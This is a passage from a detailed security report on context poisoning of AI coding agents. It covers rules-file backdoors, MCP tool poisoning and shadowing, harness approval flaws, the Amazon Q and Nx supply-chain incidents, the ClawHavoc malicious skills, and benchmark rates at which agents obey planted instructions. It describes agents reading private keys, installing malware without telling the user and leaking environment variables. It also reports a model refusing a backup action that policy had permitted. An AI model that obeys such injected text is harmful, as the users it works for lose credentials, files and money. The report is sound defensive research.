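Pillar informed Cursor of the risk on February 26. Cursor answered on March 6 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it repeated that answer after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub took a similar position on March 12, saying that users must review Copilot's suggestions before accepting them. That is reasonable for the web page, where a careful reviewer could spot the extra line, but reviewers couldn't see the hidden text in the rules file, even on GitHub's own page for approving changes.

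GitHub addressed this part of the problem on May 1, when its website began to display a warning on files with hidden Unicode text. The notice (GitHub, 2025) refers readers to Pillar's research. Invisible characters are fairly easy to catch because a program can search for them and few coding rules need them. But an attacker can also work without them. Karliner suggests that a rule could make the agent prefer a weak encryption method, and an attacker could write that rule in plain, visible words. The warning would not appear, and a reviewer would need to know enough about encryption to see the problem.

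### Instructions in a tool's description

Users normally see even less of a tool description than of a rules file. In *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025), Invariant Labs, a company that develops guardrails for agents, described an attack through these descriptions and named it tool poisoning.

The researchers built an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also took a plain-text note that wasn't used in the sum. In the tool's description, the researchers told the model to first read two files and copy their contents into the note, and said the tool would fail otherwise. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains passwords or keys for other services. The other was a private key for logging in to remote machines. They also told the model to distract the user with an explanation of the mathematics. When the researchers used the tool in Cursor, the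 agent read the files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers.

Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of what the agent was about to send, and even its extended view left out the private key. The user who approved the addition had no way of knowing that the call would also send the key to the attacker.

In another experiment, the attack did not require the agent to run the attacker's tool. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends e-mail and to a malicious one that again offered addition. In the addition tool's description, they wrote that, for technical reasons, all e-mail had to go to a certain address. When the user asked for a message to someone else, the agent used the trusted e-mail tool to send it to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It works because the harness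 loads the descriptions from all connected servers into one context, where text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools.

The notification also warns of a "rug pull", in which a server's operator changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. It explains how this could happen but doesn't report a test of it. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier among the affected providers, although both experiments used Cursor. It doesn't include any vendor's reply or give the number of test runs.

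Invariant Labs classes tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, and Willison discusses it in the same terms. This report also counts tool poisoning and the Rules File Backdoor as context poisoning, because in each case the harness loads the attacker's text as guidance. Willison attributes the underlying problem to language models accepting convincing text from anyone. That is a fair description of how the model fails, but a filter that checks only web pages and e-mails misses poisoned tool descriptions and memories. Invariant Labs proposes that harnesses show users the full tool description and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint computed from the text, to detect later changes.

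### Approvals that covered too much

Cursor had a flaw much like the rug pull. A project that needs an MCP server on the user's machine includes a configuration file with the command that starts the server. Cursor asked for approval the first time it loaded such a configuration. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor then stored only the configuration's name and did not check whether the command had changed.

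An attacker with write access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless command, wait until a colleague approved it, and replace it with a malicious one. In the researchers' demonstration, the new command gave them control of the colleague's machine every time the colleague opened the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as vulnerable. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again after any change to the configuration, even an added space. Tenable rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and says nobody exploited it before its disclosure.

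Claude Code had related problems. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported them to Anthropic between July and October 2025 and described them in *Caught in the Hook* after Anthropic had fixed them. Claude Code reads project settings from a file in the repository, the shared folder where a team keeps its code, so each developer doesn't have to configure the agent separately. But anyone who can change the repository can also change the settings on every colleague's machine.

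Donenfeld and Vanunu began with hooks, adding one that opened the calculator when Claude Code started. Claude Code displayed its trust prompt, which a harness shows before it treats a folder's files and settings as trusted. The wording suggested that Claude Code would request approval again before running anything, but the calculator opened as soon as the researchers accepted. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

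The other two flaws didn't require the user to accept anything. To exploit the first, CVE-2025-59536, the researchers used settings that automatically approve a project's MCP servers. These settings could come from the repository, so an attacker could supply both a command and its approval. The calculator now appeared on top of the trust prompt, before the user could answer.

To exploit CVE-2026-21852, they changed the web address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt, and each contained the user's API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer. An attacker would have received the key of anyone who started Claude Code in a repository that set this address to the attacker's server.

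| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Identifier and date of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: a changed MCP command keeps its approval | July 16, 2025 | July 29, 2025 | CVE-2025-54136, August 2025 |
| Claude Code: hooks run without separate approval | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, August 29, 2025 |
| Claude Code: MCP commands run before consent | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, October 3, 2025 |
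| Claude Code: API key leaks before consent | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, January 21, 2026 |

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists both CVE numbers for Claude Code. *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) gives 1.0.111 as the fixed version and a severity of 8.7 out of 10. *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* gives version 2.0.65 and a severity of 5.3. Both scores come from GitHub. The second may be too low for a team that shares files through Anthropic's service. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave access to all the files in the team's shared workspace, including those uploaded by colleagues. The service doesn't allow anyone to download uploaded files, but the researchers asked Claude to make a copy of one, which they could then download.

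In all four cases, the harness ran the command or sent the key without the model deciding to do so. OWASP's broad entry on memory and context poisoning would include some of them, but they are better understood as ordinary software flaws. Even a model that never obeyed an attacker would not have prevented them, but an update to the harness fixed each bug. That kind of update cannot stop a model from following a malicious rule in a file it is supposed to follow.

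Even after the fixes, a user who accepts the trust prompt for a hostile project may let that project run commands. The Amazon Web Services bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes such a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant, where commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically once the user had trusted the project. Developers often open unfamiliar projects, and Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that they tend to regard configuration files as harmless background data.

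### Amazon Q: a wiper that didn't run

While Check Point's researchers were reporting these flaws, somebody tampered with Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reported that the extension had more than 950,000 installations, though that figure doesn't show how many users received the altered version.

The hacker told 404 Media that getting in had taken only a pull request, a proposed change to the extension's public code (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). Amazon traced the breach to an access token with excessive rights in the system that builds the extension. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the next release automatically included that code, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

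JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes how the new code started Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt to delete the user's local files and cloud resources. AWS says that a syntax error kept the code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's systems. According to SC Media, the hacker had claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's "security theater". The syntax error is consistent with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

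Accounts differ on how long the altered version was available. Red Hot Cyber reports that the hacker inserted the code on July 13 and that Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on July 17. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), researchers alerted Amazon on July 23 and a clean version followed the next day. These dates imply that the altered version was available for six or seven days, while Fortune (2025) says it was available for two.

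### Nx: malware that asked agents to search for secrets

A month later, an attack of this type did work. Nx is a tool that JavaScript developers use to build and test large projects, and they install it from the registry npm. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker exploited a weakness in the automated workflows of the Nx repository, according to the official advisory that Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* summarises.
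2. On August 24, a malicious change to a workflow sent the attacker the token for publishing Nx packages, as the security company Snyk reconstructed it.
3. On August 26 and 27, the attacker published altered versions of Nx. Kodem's *Vulnerability Alert* (2025) says that they contained a script that ran automatically after installation.
4. The script looked for installed command-line agents, specifically Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted them to list files likely to contain secrets. It started them with options that turn off their requests for approval.
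5. The script uploaded what it had collected to new public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where strangers could read it too.

The Nx incident's identifier is CVE-2025-10894 (GitLab, 2025). The security company Wiz found that the malicious code worked only on Linux and macOS (The Hacker News, 2025). In the same article, another company, StepSecurity, calls the incident the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply chain attack. Snyk more cautiously calls it "likely one of the first documented cases" of malware using such assistants to find and steal data. The Amazon Q hacker had tried to start an agent in much the same way a month earlier, so Nx was at most the first case that did any damage.

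The agents' part in that damage is easy to exaggerate. Wiz found that the malware also searched systematically for sensitive files and collected login keys, so victims without an AI agent were still at risk. But an agent is useful to an attacker because a request in ordinary language can cover file names the attacker didn't foresee, and a security program may not flag a developer's usual assistant for reading the developer's files.

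The Amazon Q and Nx attacks were not context poisoning, in which an attacker plants text and relies on the agent to carry out the rest of the attack. In both cases, the attacker first got conventional code onto the victim's machine, and that code started an agent already installed there and gave it a request, much as the user might. The attacker left nothing in a rules file, tool description or memory for the agent to load in a later session.

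The Amazon Q case is the closer of the two to context poisoning, because the attacker altered part of an AI product. But the added code only passed the agent a one-time prompt. The attack would have been context poisoning if the attacker had rewritten the standing instructions that Amazon Q loads in every session. Counting these two incidents as context poisoning would date its criminal use to the summer of 2025 and make the rise to the campaigns of 2026 look smoother than the evidence supports.

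### Agent Skills

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025. Skills are well suited to context poisoning because they combine the natural-language guidance of a rules file with the code and lasting approval of an MCP server.

Li and colleagues compare skills with earlier ways of extending a language model. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran on their developers' servers. A plugin could perform only the operations listed in its manifest, a formal list of its functions, and had to pass a review before OpenAI put it in the store. MCP also uses a formal description of each tool's inputs, but it has no compulsory review and allows servers to run on the user's machine. Skills have no such description, so their authors can write whatever procedure the agent should follow, and the major marketplaces publish them without a mandatory security review.

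Each step removed both a safeguard and an obstacle for honest authors. Li and colleagues say few people adopted plugins because they required programming skills and could not express a long procedure. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. But an accountant who has never programmed can write a useful skill about closing the books at the end of the month. Anthropic released the skill format as an open standard in December 2025, and it now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Community marketplaces now list hundreds of thousands of skills.

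Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources. This leaves the judgement to the user, as Cursor's response to Pillar did, and a skill with scripts is harder to judge than a short list of coding rules. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025 security researchers used a skill to run real ransomware with only one approval from the user. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them.

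## February 2026: malicious skills flood the ClawHub registry

Criminals began using skills in attacks within weeks of that demonstration. They targeted users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram. Peter Steinberger created the agent, and it quickly collected more than 141,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, according to the abstract of *ClawdPwned*. It also appears in reports from early 2026 as Clawdbot or Moltbot, because a trademark request had led to a name change.

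Like a coding agent, OpenClaw can access the user's whole computer unless the user puts it in a sandbox, as VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) points out. Many people also connect it to their e-mail, calendar and WhatsApp account, which gives its skills access to those too.

Most users get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, which at first reviewed them very little. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no evidence that any security software scanned the skills. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes, and in many cases the harmful command was in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. Snyk mentions a "limited" automatic check, but if ClawHub had one, it didn't stop these malicious skills.

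### From 14 skills to several hundred

OpenSourceMalware is a community site where researchers share findings about malicious software packages. Paul McCarty published the report there on February 1 and updated it on the next two days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. The number of skills counted rose with each version. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* cites at least 14 skills uploaded between January 27 and 29. The last version of the report gives 28 for those days and describes a second group of 386, published from January 31 to February 2. The 386 seems to be the total for both groups, since the table behind it includes the first group's publishers. It also includes a few skills that McCarty marks as not malicious.

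At about the same time, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, because they used nearly identical tactics. Three of the other six downloaded their malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, so they probably belong to it too. Koi wrote its report in the voice of its researcher Oren Yomtov's OpenClaw agent, but Yomtov checked every finding himself.

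About a third of the ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others posed as YouTube summarisers, share price trackers or software updaters, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program. The attackers published many skills repeatedly with a few random characters added to the name. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 copies of a single updater.

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one of the imitations of ClawHub's program, a skill called "clawhub" that promised faster publishing through "advanced caching and compression". A Snyk researcher identified it on February 2, when it had 7,743 downloads, and ClawHub removed it on February 3. Later that day, another researcher found it back on the registry as "clawdhub1", which had nearly 100 installations when Snyk published its warning on February 4.

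A day later, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in *Technical Report*, a broader Snyk study, and found eight still available. They credit OpenSourceMalware with documenting the first coordinated malware campaign through skills. They also warn that publishers can inflate download figures, so the 7,743 downloads are a poor measure of how many people the attackers reached. Downloading a skill also wasn't enough to cause an infection, since the victim still had to install the extra program.

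Two other reports covered much the same skills. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, warned its clients about 472 of them, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem*. In late February, Trend Micro described 39 skills that overlapped heavily with Koi's 341. Adding the reports' figures would count many skills several times.

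### The missing prerequisite

Nearly all these skills used the same method:

1. The attacker publishes a skill with a useful purpose and professional-looking documentation. In the first skills, it ran to 500 to 700 lines.
2. In the documentation, the attacker claims that the skill needs another program to work. The first skills repeated this warning in the setup, troubleshooting and summary sections.
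3. Windows users get a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, with the password beside it. Automated scanners can't see inside such an archive, but a person who follows the instructions can open it.
4. Mac users get a link to a page on a site for sharing text or code. The page contains a command to paste into the terminal. The command displays the address of a plausible installer, while an encoded part of it fetches a script from the attacker's server.
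5. The script downloads the malware, removes the marking that makes macOS check downloaded programs, and starts it.

On Macs the malware was an infostealer, a program that steals credentials and private files. Koi, VirusTotal and Trend Micro identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was a new strain of NovaStealer, but Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* matched a file of the same name to Atomic Stealer.

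Trend Micro ran the malware to see what it took. The malware first showed a fake dialog box asking for the Mac's password, then requested permission to control the Finder, the Mac's file manager. Many OpenClaw users may already have granted that permission. It packed up documents, notes, saved passwords and private keys and uploaded them. It can also steal browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

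The malware did not upload files named .env, where developers often keep the keys for language model services, although OpenSourceMalware had expected it to, based on its code. An attacker interested in AI agents would be unlikely to leave those files behind. The operators seem to have found a new way to deliver a general-purpose infostealer that they had earlier spread through pirated Mac software.

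### Why the payload stayed outside the skill

VirusTotal, which scans files with about seventy antivirus engines, describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no engine flagged because the package contained almost no code. Several engines flagged the Windows program it linked to, and 16 flagged the Mac program. If the attacker had bundled those programs with the skill, an ordinary scan would probably have caught them. VirusTotal's analysts conclude that "the malware is the workflow", meaning that the danger lay in the steps the skill prescribed.

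An outside page also lets the attacker replace the malware at any time without publishing a new version of the skill. Unit 42 observed this with the text-sharing sites. The registry would have no new version to review, and a researcher who opened the link at the wrong time might find nothing harmful.

Registries can't easily forbid such links, because legitimate skills use them too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose skill regularly checks for new versions of its own instructions and downloads them. Whoever runs Moltbook could therefore send malicious instructions to all its users. The researchers, who put the number of users at 1.5 million, don't accuse Moltbook of doing this.

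Because hundreds of skills depended on one server, researchers could connect them more easily, and Snyk could advise companies to block a single address. The three skills Koi found that were not part of ClawHavoc and did not use its server had harmful code in the package itself. Two were working search tools for the betting site Polymarket. Around line 180 of their code, one added line gave the attacker control of the computer whenever somebody ran a search. Koi thinks the attacker chose that place because reviewers tend to look at installation steps first. The third, a weather tool, read OpenClaw's settings file, which can contain credentials, and sent it to a public web service.

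### Variants of the method

Unit 42's later summary of the early campaigns includes three variants that make the damage harder to contain.

Some of the fake updaters set up a scheduled task that stayed in contact with the attacker's server even after the user had removed the skill. Trend Micro's samples of Atomic Stealer had no such mechanism. In either case, removing the skill did not revoke the stolen passwords and keys.

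Another group of skills, aimed at people who bet on bitcoin prices, sent the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets to the attacker through Telegram's bot API, so blocking the server that the other campaigns shared would not have stopped the theft. The attacker needed no infostealer, because anyone with a wallet's private key can move its coins.

In the third variant, one publisher put the same malicious payload into most of the skills in its catalogue, to get as many installations as possible before anyone noticed. Unit 42 doesn't name the publisher, but an account that published 354 of the 386 skills in OpenSourceMalware's table fits the description. VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from that account by February 2 and found all of them malicious. One person or group with an upload script may therefore have been responsible for more than nine-tenths of the apparent surge in malicious skills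 on ClawHub.

### Deceiving the user or the agent

Whether ClawHavoc was context poisoning depends on whether people or agents acted on the attackers' text. Most of the early reports describe a trick played on people. OpenSourceMalware and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* both compare it to ClickFix, a scam in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command themselves, supposedly to fix a problem. In Koi's example, the attacker asks the reader to copy a script and paste it into the terminal. An agent with shell access would not need to paste anything, and the same page would have worked on a site with no AI.

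In Trend Micro's example, the attackers use a one- or two-line notice, with a link, to present a command-line program as a requirement for using the skill. OpenClaw opened the link and read the installation instructions, but whether it followed them depended on the model. The agent recognised the trick and stopped when running Claude Opus 4.5, but with GPT-4o, an older model, it either installed the program without telling the user or kept asking the user to install it.

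Both results with GPT-4o are context poisoning, because text in an installed skill changed what the agent did. When the agent kept asking, the attacker still had to deceive the user, but the request came from the user's own assistant, which people may trust more than a stranger's web page. Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it ran the test, so it is unclear how often either model would behave as it did.

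Trend Micro's view that the attackers shifted from deceiving humans to manipulating agents is doubtful, given the overlap with Koi's list. If the skills are largely the same, the attackers may have written setup instructions that either a person or an agent could follow. Unit 42 also writes that the false prerequisite "instructed the agent" to run the command, while Koi and VirusTotal describe the same method as aimed at users. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenClaw reads SKILL.md whenever it uses the skill, and the user may read it too.

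Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills. They define it as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose, and their examples include any instructions in an encoded form, so an encoded command meant for a person to paste could count. The figure shows that deceptive text was common, but it does not establish that nine in ten of these skills relied on an agent to obey it.

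The clearest cases of context poisoning in their report were two skills from one publisher, neither of which contained malware. The skills made the agent add invisible characters to everything it wrote and tried to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. The researchers list them as malicious but acknowledge that they took no harmful action as such.

| Skills | Who or what carries out the harmful step | Context poisoning? |
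|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc, as Koi describes it | The user, by pasting a command or opening an archive | No, unless the agent passes on or follows the instructions |
| The 39 skills in Trend Micro's report | The agent, or the user at the agent's urging | Yes, with a model that complies |
| Polymarket search tools and weather tool | Code inside the skill | No, the agent only starts a trojan |
| Skills that add invisible characters | The agent, in everything it writes | Yes, though without theft |

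Context poisoning was therefore possible in much of the February wave, and Trend Micro showed it working with one model. Nobody has established how many victims lost their credentials because an agent followed the text and how many pasted the command themselves.

### Removal and screening

ClawHub was slow to respond at first. OpenSourceMalware contacted Steinberger and ClawHub's administrators several times, and it took Steinberger's reply to one of its posts to mean that his team would not remove the skills. Most were still in ClawHub's public code repository at that point. By the last update of the report, ClawHub had deleted three of the seven publishers' accounts, including the largest. Koi gave ClawHub its full list for removal. Secure Blink says that on February 2 or 3 Steinberger also added a way for users to report suspicious skills.

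User reports help only after someone has found a malicious skill, and clawdhub1 appeared within a day after its predecessor was removed. On February 7, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan everything on ClawHub, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. VirusTotal had offered to help five days earlier.

According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each published skill into an archive, computes a hash and checks whether VirusTotal already has a record of it. If not, ClawHub uploads the whole package. VirusTotal then scans it for known malware, and a Gemini language model reads SKILL.md and any scripts to determine what the skill would do. ClawHub approves skills that get a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks the download of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

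The language model matters most for skills like ClawHavoc's, which contain no malware for an antivirus engine to recognise. It had correctly flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill for sending users to an untrusted program. But Trend Micro, which studied 39 skills, found that VirusTotal labelled one of them benign. The daily scan can also miss an attacker who changes only the outside page, because the package stays the same. OpenClaw acknowledged that a carefully written prompt injection could get past the scan, and told users that a clean result didn't mean a skill was safe.

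ClawHub also introduced its own review, ClawScan, in which a language model compares what a skill does with its stated purpose. ClawScan appears to have been running by February 11, the date of a verdict from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on ClawHub's page *Skill Audit* (2026). A later audit page, ClawHub's *Openclaw Skill Scanner* (2026), explains that ClawScan reads a skill's files and description but doesn't run the skill.

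By the end of May, ClawScan was using three other scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues), describes what each one does. VirusTotal looks mainly for malicious programs in the package. A second scanner searches the text and code for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords or downloads from untrusted sources. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to judge the skill's instructions and the access it expects. A model from OpenAI then weighs the results and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. None of the three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill, and some malicious skills later got through.

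OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* confirms that anyone can still publish on ClawHub, so the screening has to catch malicious uploads from each new account. The screening also covers only ClawHub. In late February, after ClawHub had taken down all 39 skills in Trend Micro's report, their code remained in ClawHub's GitHub repository, and Trend Micro found malicious skills from the campaign on two other registries, SkillsMP and skills.sh.

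## Tests of how often agents obey poisoned instructions

In Trend Micro's test with OpenClaw, one model stopped at a malicious skill and another followed its instructions, but Trend Micro gave no rates. Several academic groups measured obedience to poisoned instructions more carefully in 2026 and reported rates from under 3% to almost 80%. The rates differ partly because the groups tested different models and harnesses, and partly because they defined success differently.

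### Skill-Inject

The first of these tests, *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. The researchers added hostile instructions to 23 skills for jobs such as editing presentations or handling e-mail. They assumed that the user had already installed the skill and that the attacker could insert a short passage into SKILL.md. In stronger versions, the attacker could also add a script to the skill or a sentence to its description. The researchers paired the instructions with ordinary tasks to make 202 cases, which they used to test Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each running models from its own maker.

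In 76 cases the instruction is openly harmful, such as to delete the user's files, or to encrypt them and send the password to the attacker. The other 126 cases are contextual, meaning the instruction is harmful only in some circumstances. In one, the agent is told to upload a copy of every edited presentation to a backup server, which is a sensible precaution if the user's company runs the server and theft if it doesn't. The agent cannot tell from the skill which is the case.

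The researchers therefore ran the contextual cases under three conditions: with no policy, with a policy in the agent's standing instructions that permitted the action, and with one that forbade it. They regard obedience as a clear security failure only when the policy forbade the action. After each run, a second language model searched the agent's output, files and command history for signs that the agent had carried out the instruction.

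In their main text, Schmotz and colleagues report success rates without a policy from 41.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The full results in their appendix list 8.6% and 67.6% for the same models and condition, and they don't explain the difference. The appendix figures are probably more reliable, because averages elsewhere in the paper can be calculated from them. In the appendix, only four of the eleven models exceeded 50%, although they write in the main text that most did.

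| Model | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, action forbidden | Openly harmful, single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
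| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 8.5% |

The warning greatly helped some models but barely helped others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is not in the table, the rate even rose slightly, from 37.4% to 41.0%.

Two of these models obeyed openly harmful instructions more often than contextual ones. "Openly harmful" describes an instruction's effect, and its wording can still seem harmless. In one case, the skill presents a script as a file integrity check, but the script deletes the user's files. Attacks with a script succeeded more often than attacks written out in SKILL.md, by 18 percentage points in the contextual cases and 9 in the openly harmful ones. In many of the script attacks, the agent ran the script without reading it.

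Schmotz and colleagues also tested three models under the policy that forbade the action, letting the attacker add a sentence to the skill's description as well as its body. The average success rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, because the harness loads the description into the system prompt at startup.

A low rate of obeying poisoned instructions isn't always a sign of good judgement. When the policy expressly permitted the action, Opus 4.5 carried it out in only 1.4% of cases, less often than with no policy. It took the permission for part of the attack, which would be a problem for a company that wanted the backups. Haiku 4.5 completed only about 65% of the users' own tasks, against 96% for Opus 4.5, so it may have failed to follow some hostile instructions for the same reason that it failed to complete legitimate tasks.

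The models did much better when reviewing skills. When asked whether they would recommend a skill, they approved at least 88% of the clean ones, and GPT-5.2-Codex approved only 7.4% of those with a hostile instruction. The same model carried out well over half of the contextual instructions it encountered during tasks. The two samples differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model recognises attacks more readily when its only task is to look for them.

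### How text gains a higher rank

The attacker in Skill-Inject starts with text inside an installed skill. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, a September paper, examined how text from a less trusted place, such as a web page, can get itself copied into a skill or an instruction file. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who analysed the skill format.)

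They describe each source that a harness loads as a triple (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*), where *s* is the text, *ρ* its role and *σ* its scope. The role marks how much priority the model should give the text. OpenAI's models use five roles, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The scope is where the text applies, which may be one session, every session in one project, or all of the user's projects. Context privilege escalation happens when text from a source the attacker controls ends up in another source with a higher role, a wider scope, or both.

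Suppose an agent opens a web page. The harness gives the page the tool role, and the page stays in the agent's context for one session. Text on the page leads the agent to add a line to the project's instruction file. From the next session on, that line has the same authority as the rest of the file and lasts as long as the file does.

How much the attacker gains depends on the harness. Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction file in the user role, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code use the system role. Li, Cui and colleagues confirmed 282 sources in 12 harnesses, 183 of which entered the context in the system role. Few users would think of some of these sources. For example, when Claude Code starts in a repository, it loads the five latest commit messages in the system role. A stranger who proposes a change to a public project can write such a message,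 and a maintainer who uses Claude Code to review the change may load it before deciding whether to accept the change.

An attacker can also exploit the rules of precedence between instruction files. If a project contains an override file, Codex loads it in place of the usual instruction file. Some projects have Codex review proposed changes automatically. An outsider can include an override file in a proposed change, and Codex then reviews that change under the outsider's rules instead of the maintainers'. The outsider might use those rules to make Codex skip the file that contains the new vulnerability.

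Skills with the same name raise a similar problem. OpenClaw and OpenCode keep the last copy they find, and Goose keeps the first. If hostile text gets the agent to copy a popular skill into the right folder with a few instructions added, the harness loads the copy instead of the original. The user has little reason to notice, since the copy still does the original's job.

To measure how far this works in practice, the researchers built a tool that paired each source with every source of higher role or wider scope in the same harness. This gave 1,761 possible paths, and the tool tested each in two runs:

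1. It placed an instruction in the lower source, telling the agent to write a second instruction into the higher one.
2. It deleted the first instruction, started the agent again with an unrelated request, and checked whether the second instruction reached the model and whether the agent obeyed it.

With GPT-5.5, the planted instruction reached the model on 1,315 paths (75% of those tested), and the agent obeyed it on 1,034 (59%). With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the agent obeyed on almost as many, 1,028. The obedience rate with GPT-5.5 ranged from 39% in Aider to 78% in Cline, with Codex at 63%. In Claude Code, the rate was 75% with GPT-5.5 and 61% with Claude Opus 4.6.

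These figures are shares of paths, so they don't measure the chance that an attack on a particular user will succeed. The second run used a harmless instruction, such as running a script that prints a greeting, which a model has less reason to refuse than an instruction to upload a private key. Some paths probably also begin in places an outsider can't easily reach, such as a configuration file.

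Li, Cui and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the risk.

### Theft worded as a compliance rule

Most of the hostile instructions in Skill-Inject state the harmful step, either in the text or in a script. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves it out, called Semantic Compliance Hijacking. The skill describes a duty in the language of company procedure, such as recording the machine's settings after each task and reporting them to a monitoring service. It contains no code, commands or ordinary web addresses. To fulfil the duty, the agent writes a program that collects the environment variables, a set of values where developers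 often keep keys, and sends them to the attacker.

The researchers wrote 12 such skills, six for stealing data and six for running a program from the attacker's server. They combined each with 50 ordinary programming tasks, for a total of 600 cases, and ran them with three models in each of three harnesses. They counted a data theft only if their own server received the complete set of secrets, and code execution only if the downloaded program ran. Each cell below gives the data theft rate, then the code execution rate.

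| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.00% / 39.67% | 43.67% / 5.33% | 77.67% / 46.67% |
| GLM-5 | 56.67% / 52.30% | 37.67% / 2.67% | 63.00% / 22.67% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.00% / 67.33% | 42.00% / 64.33% | 38.00% / 61.67% |

Liu and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that better-aligned models are more vulnerable because they give compliance rules more weight. GPT-5.4 mini, their example of a well-aligned model, leaked complete data most often on average, but MiniMax-M2.7 ran the attacker's program about twice as often. MiniMax-M2.7 also sent incomplete or harmless data in nearly half of the theft cases. If incomplete and harmless data count too, MiniMax-M2.7 made the forbidden transmission in 85% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 82%. The two models seem to have been about equally likely to obey, with GPT-5.4 mini better at identifying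 which data the skill meant.

The harness made a large difference for some models. GLM-5 ran the attacker's program in over half of the cases in OpenClaw but in fewer than 3% in Claude Code. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude Code's restrictions on what a program may do. That can't be the whole explanation, since attacks on MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded in 64% of cases under the same restrictions. Perhaps Claude Code's instructions make some models more careful.

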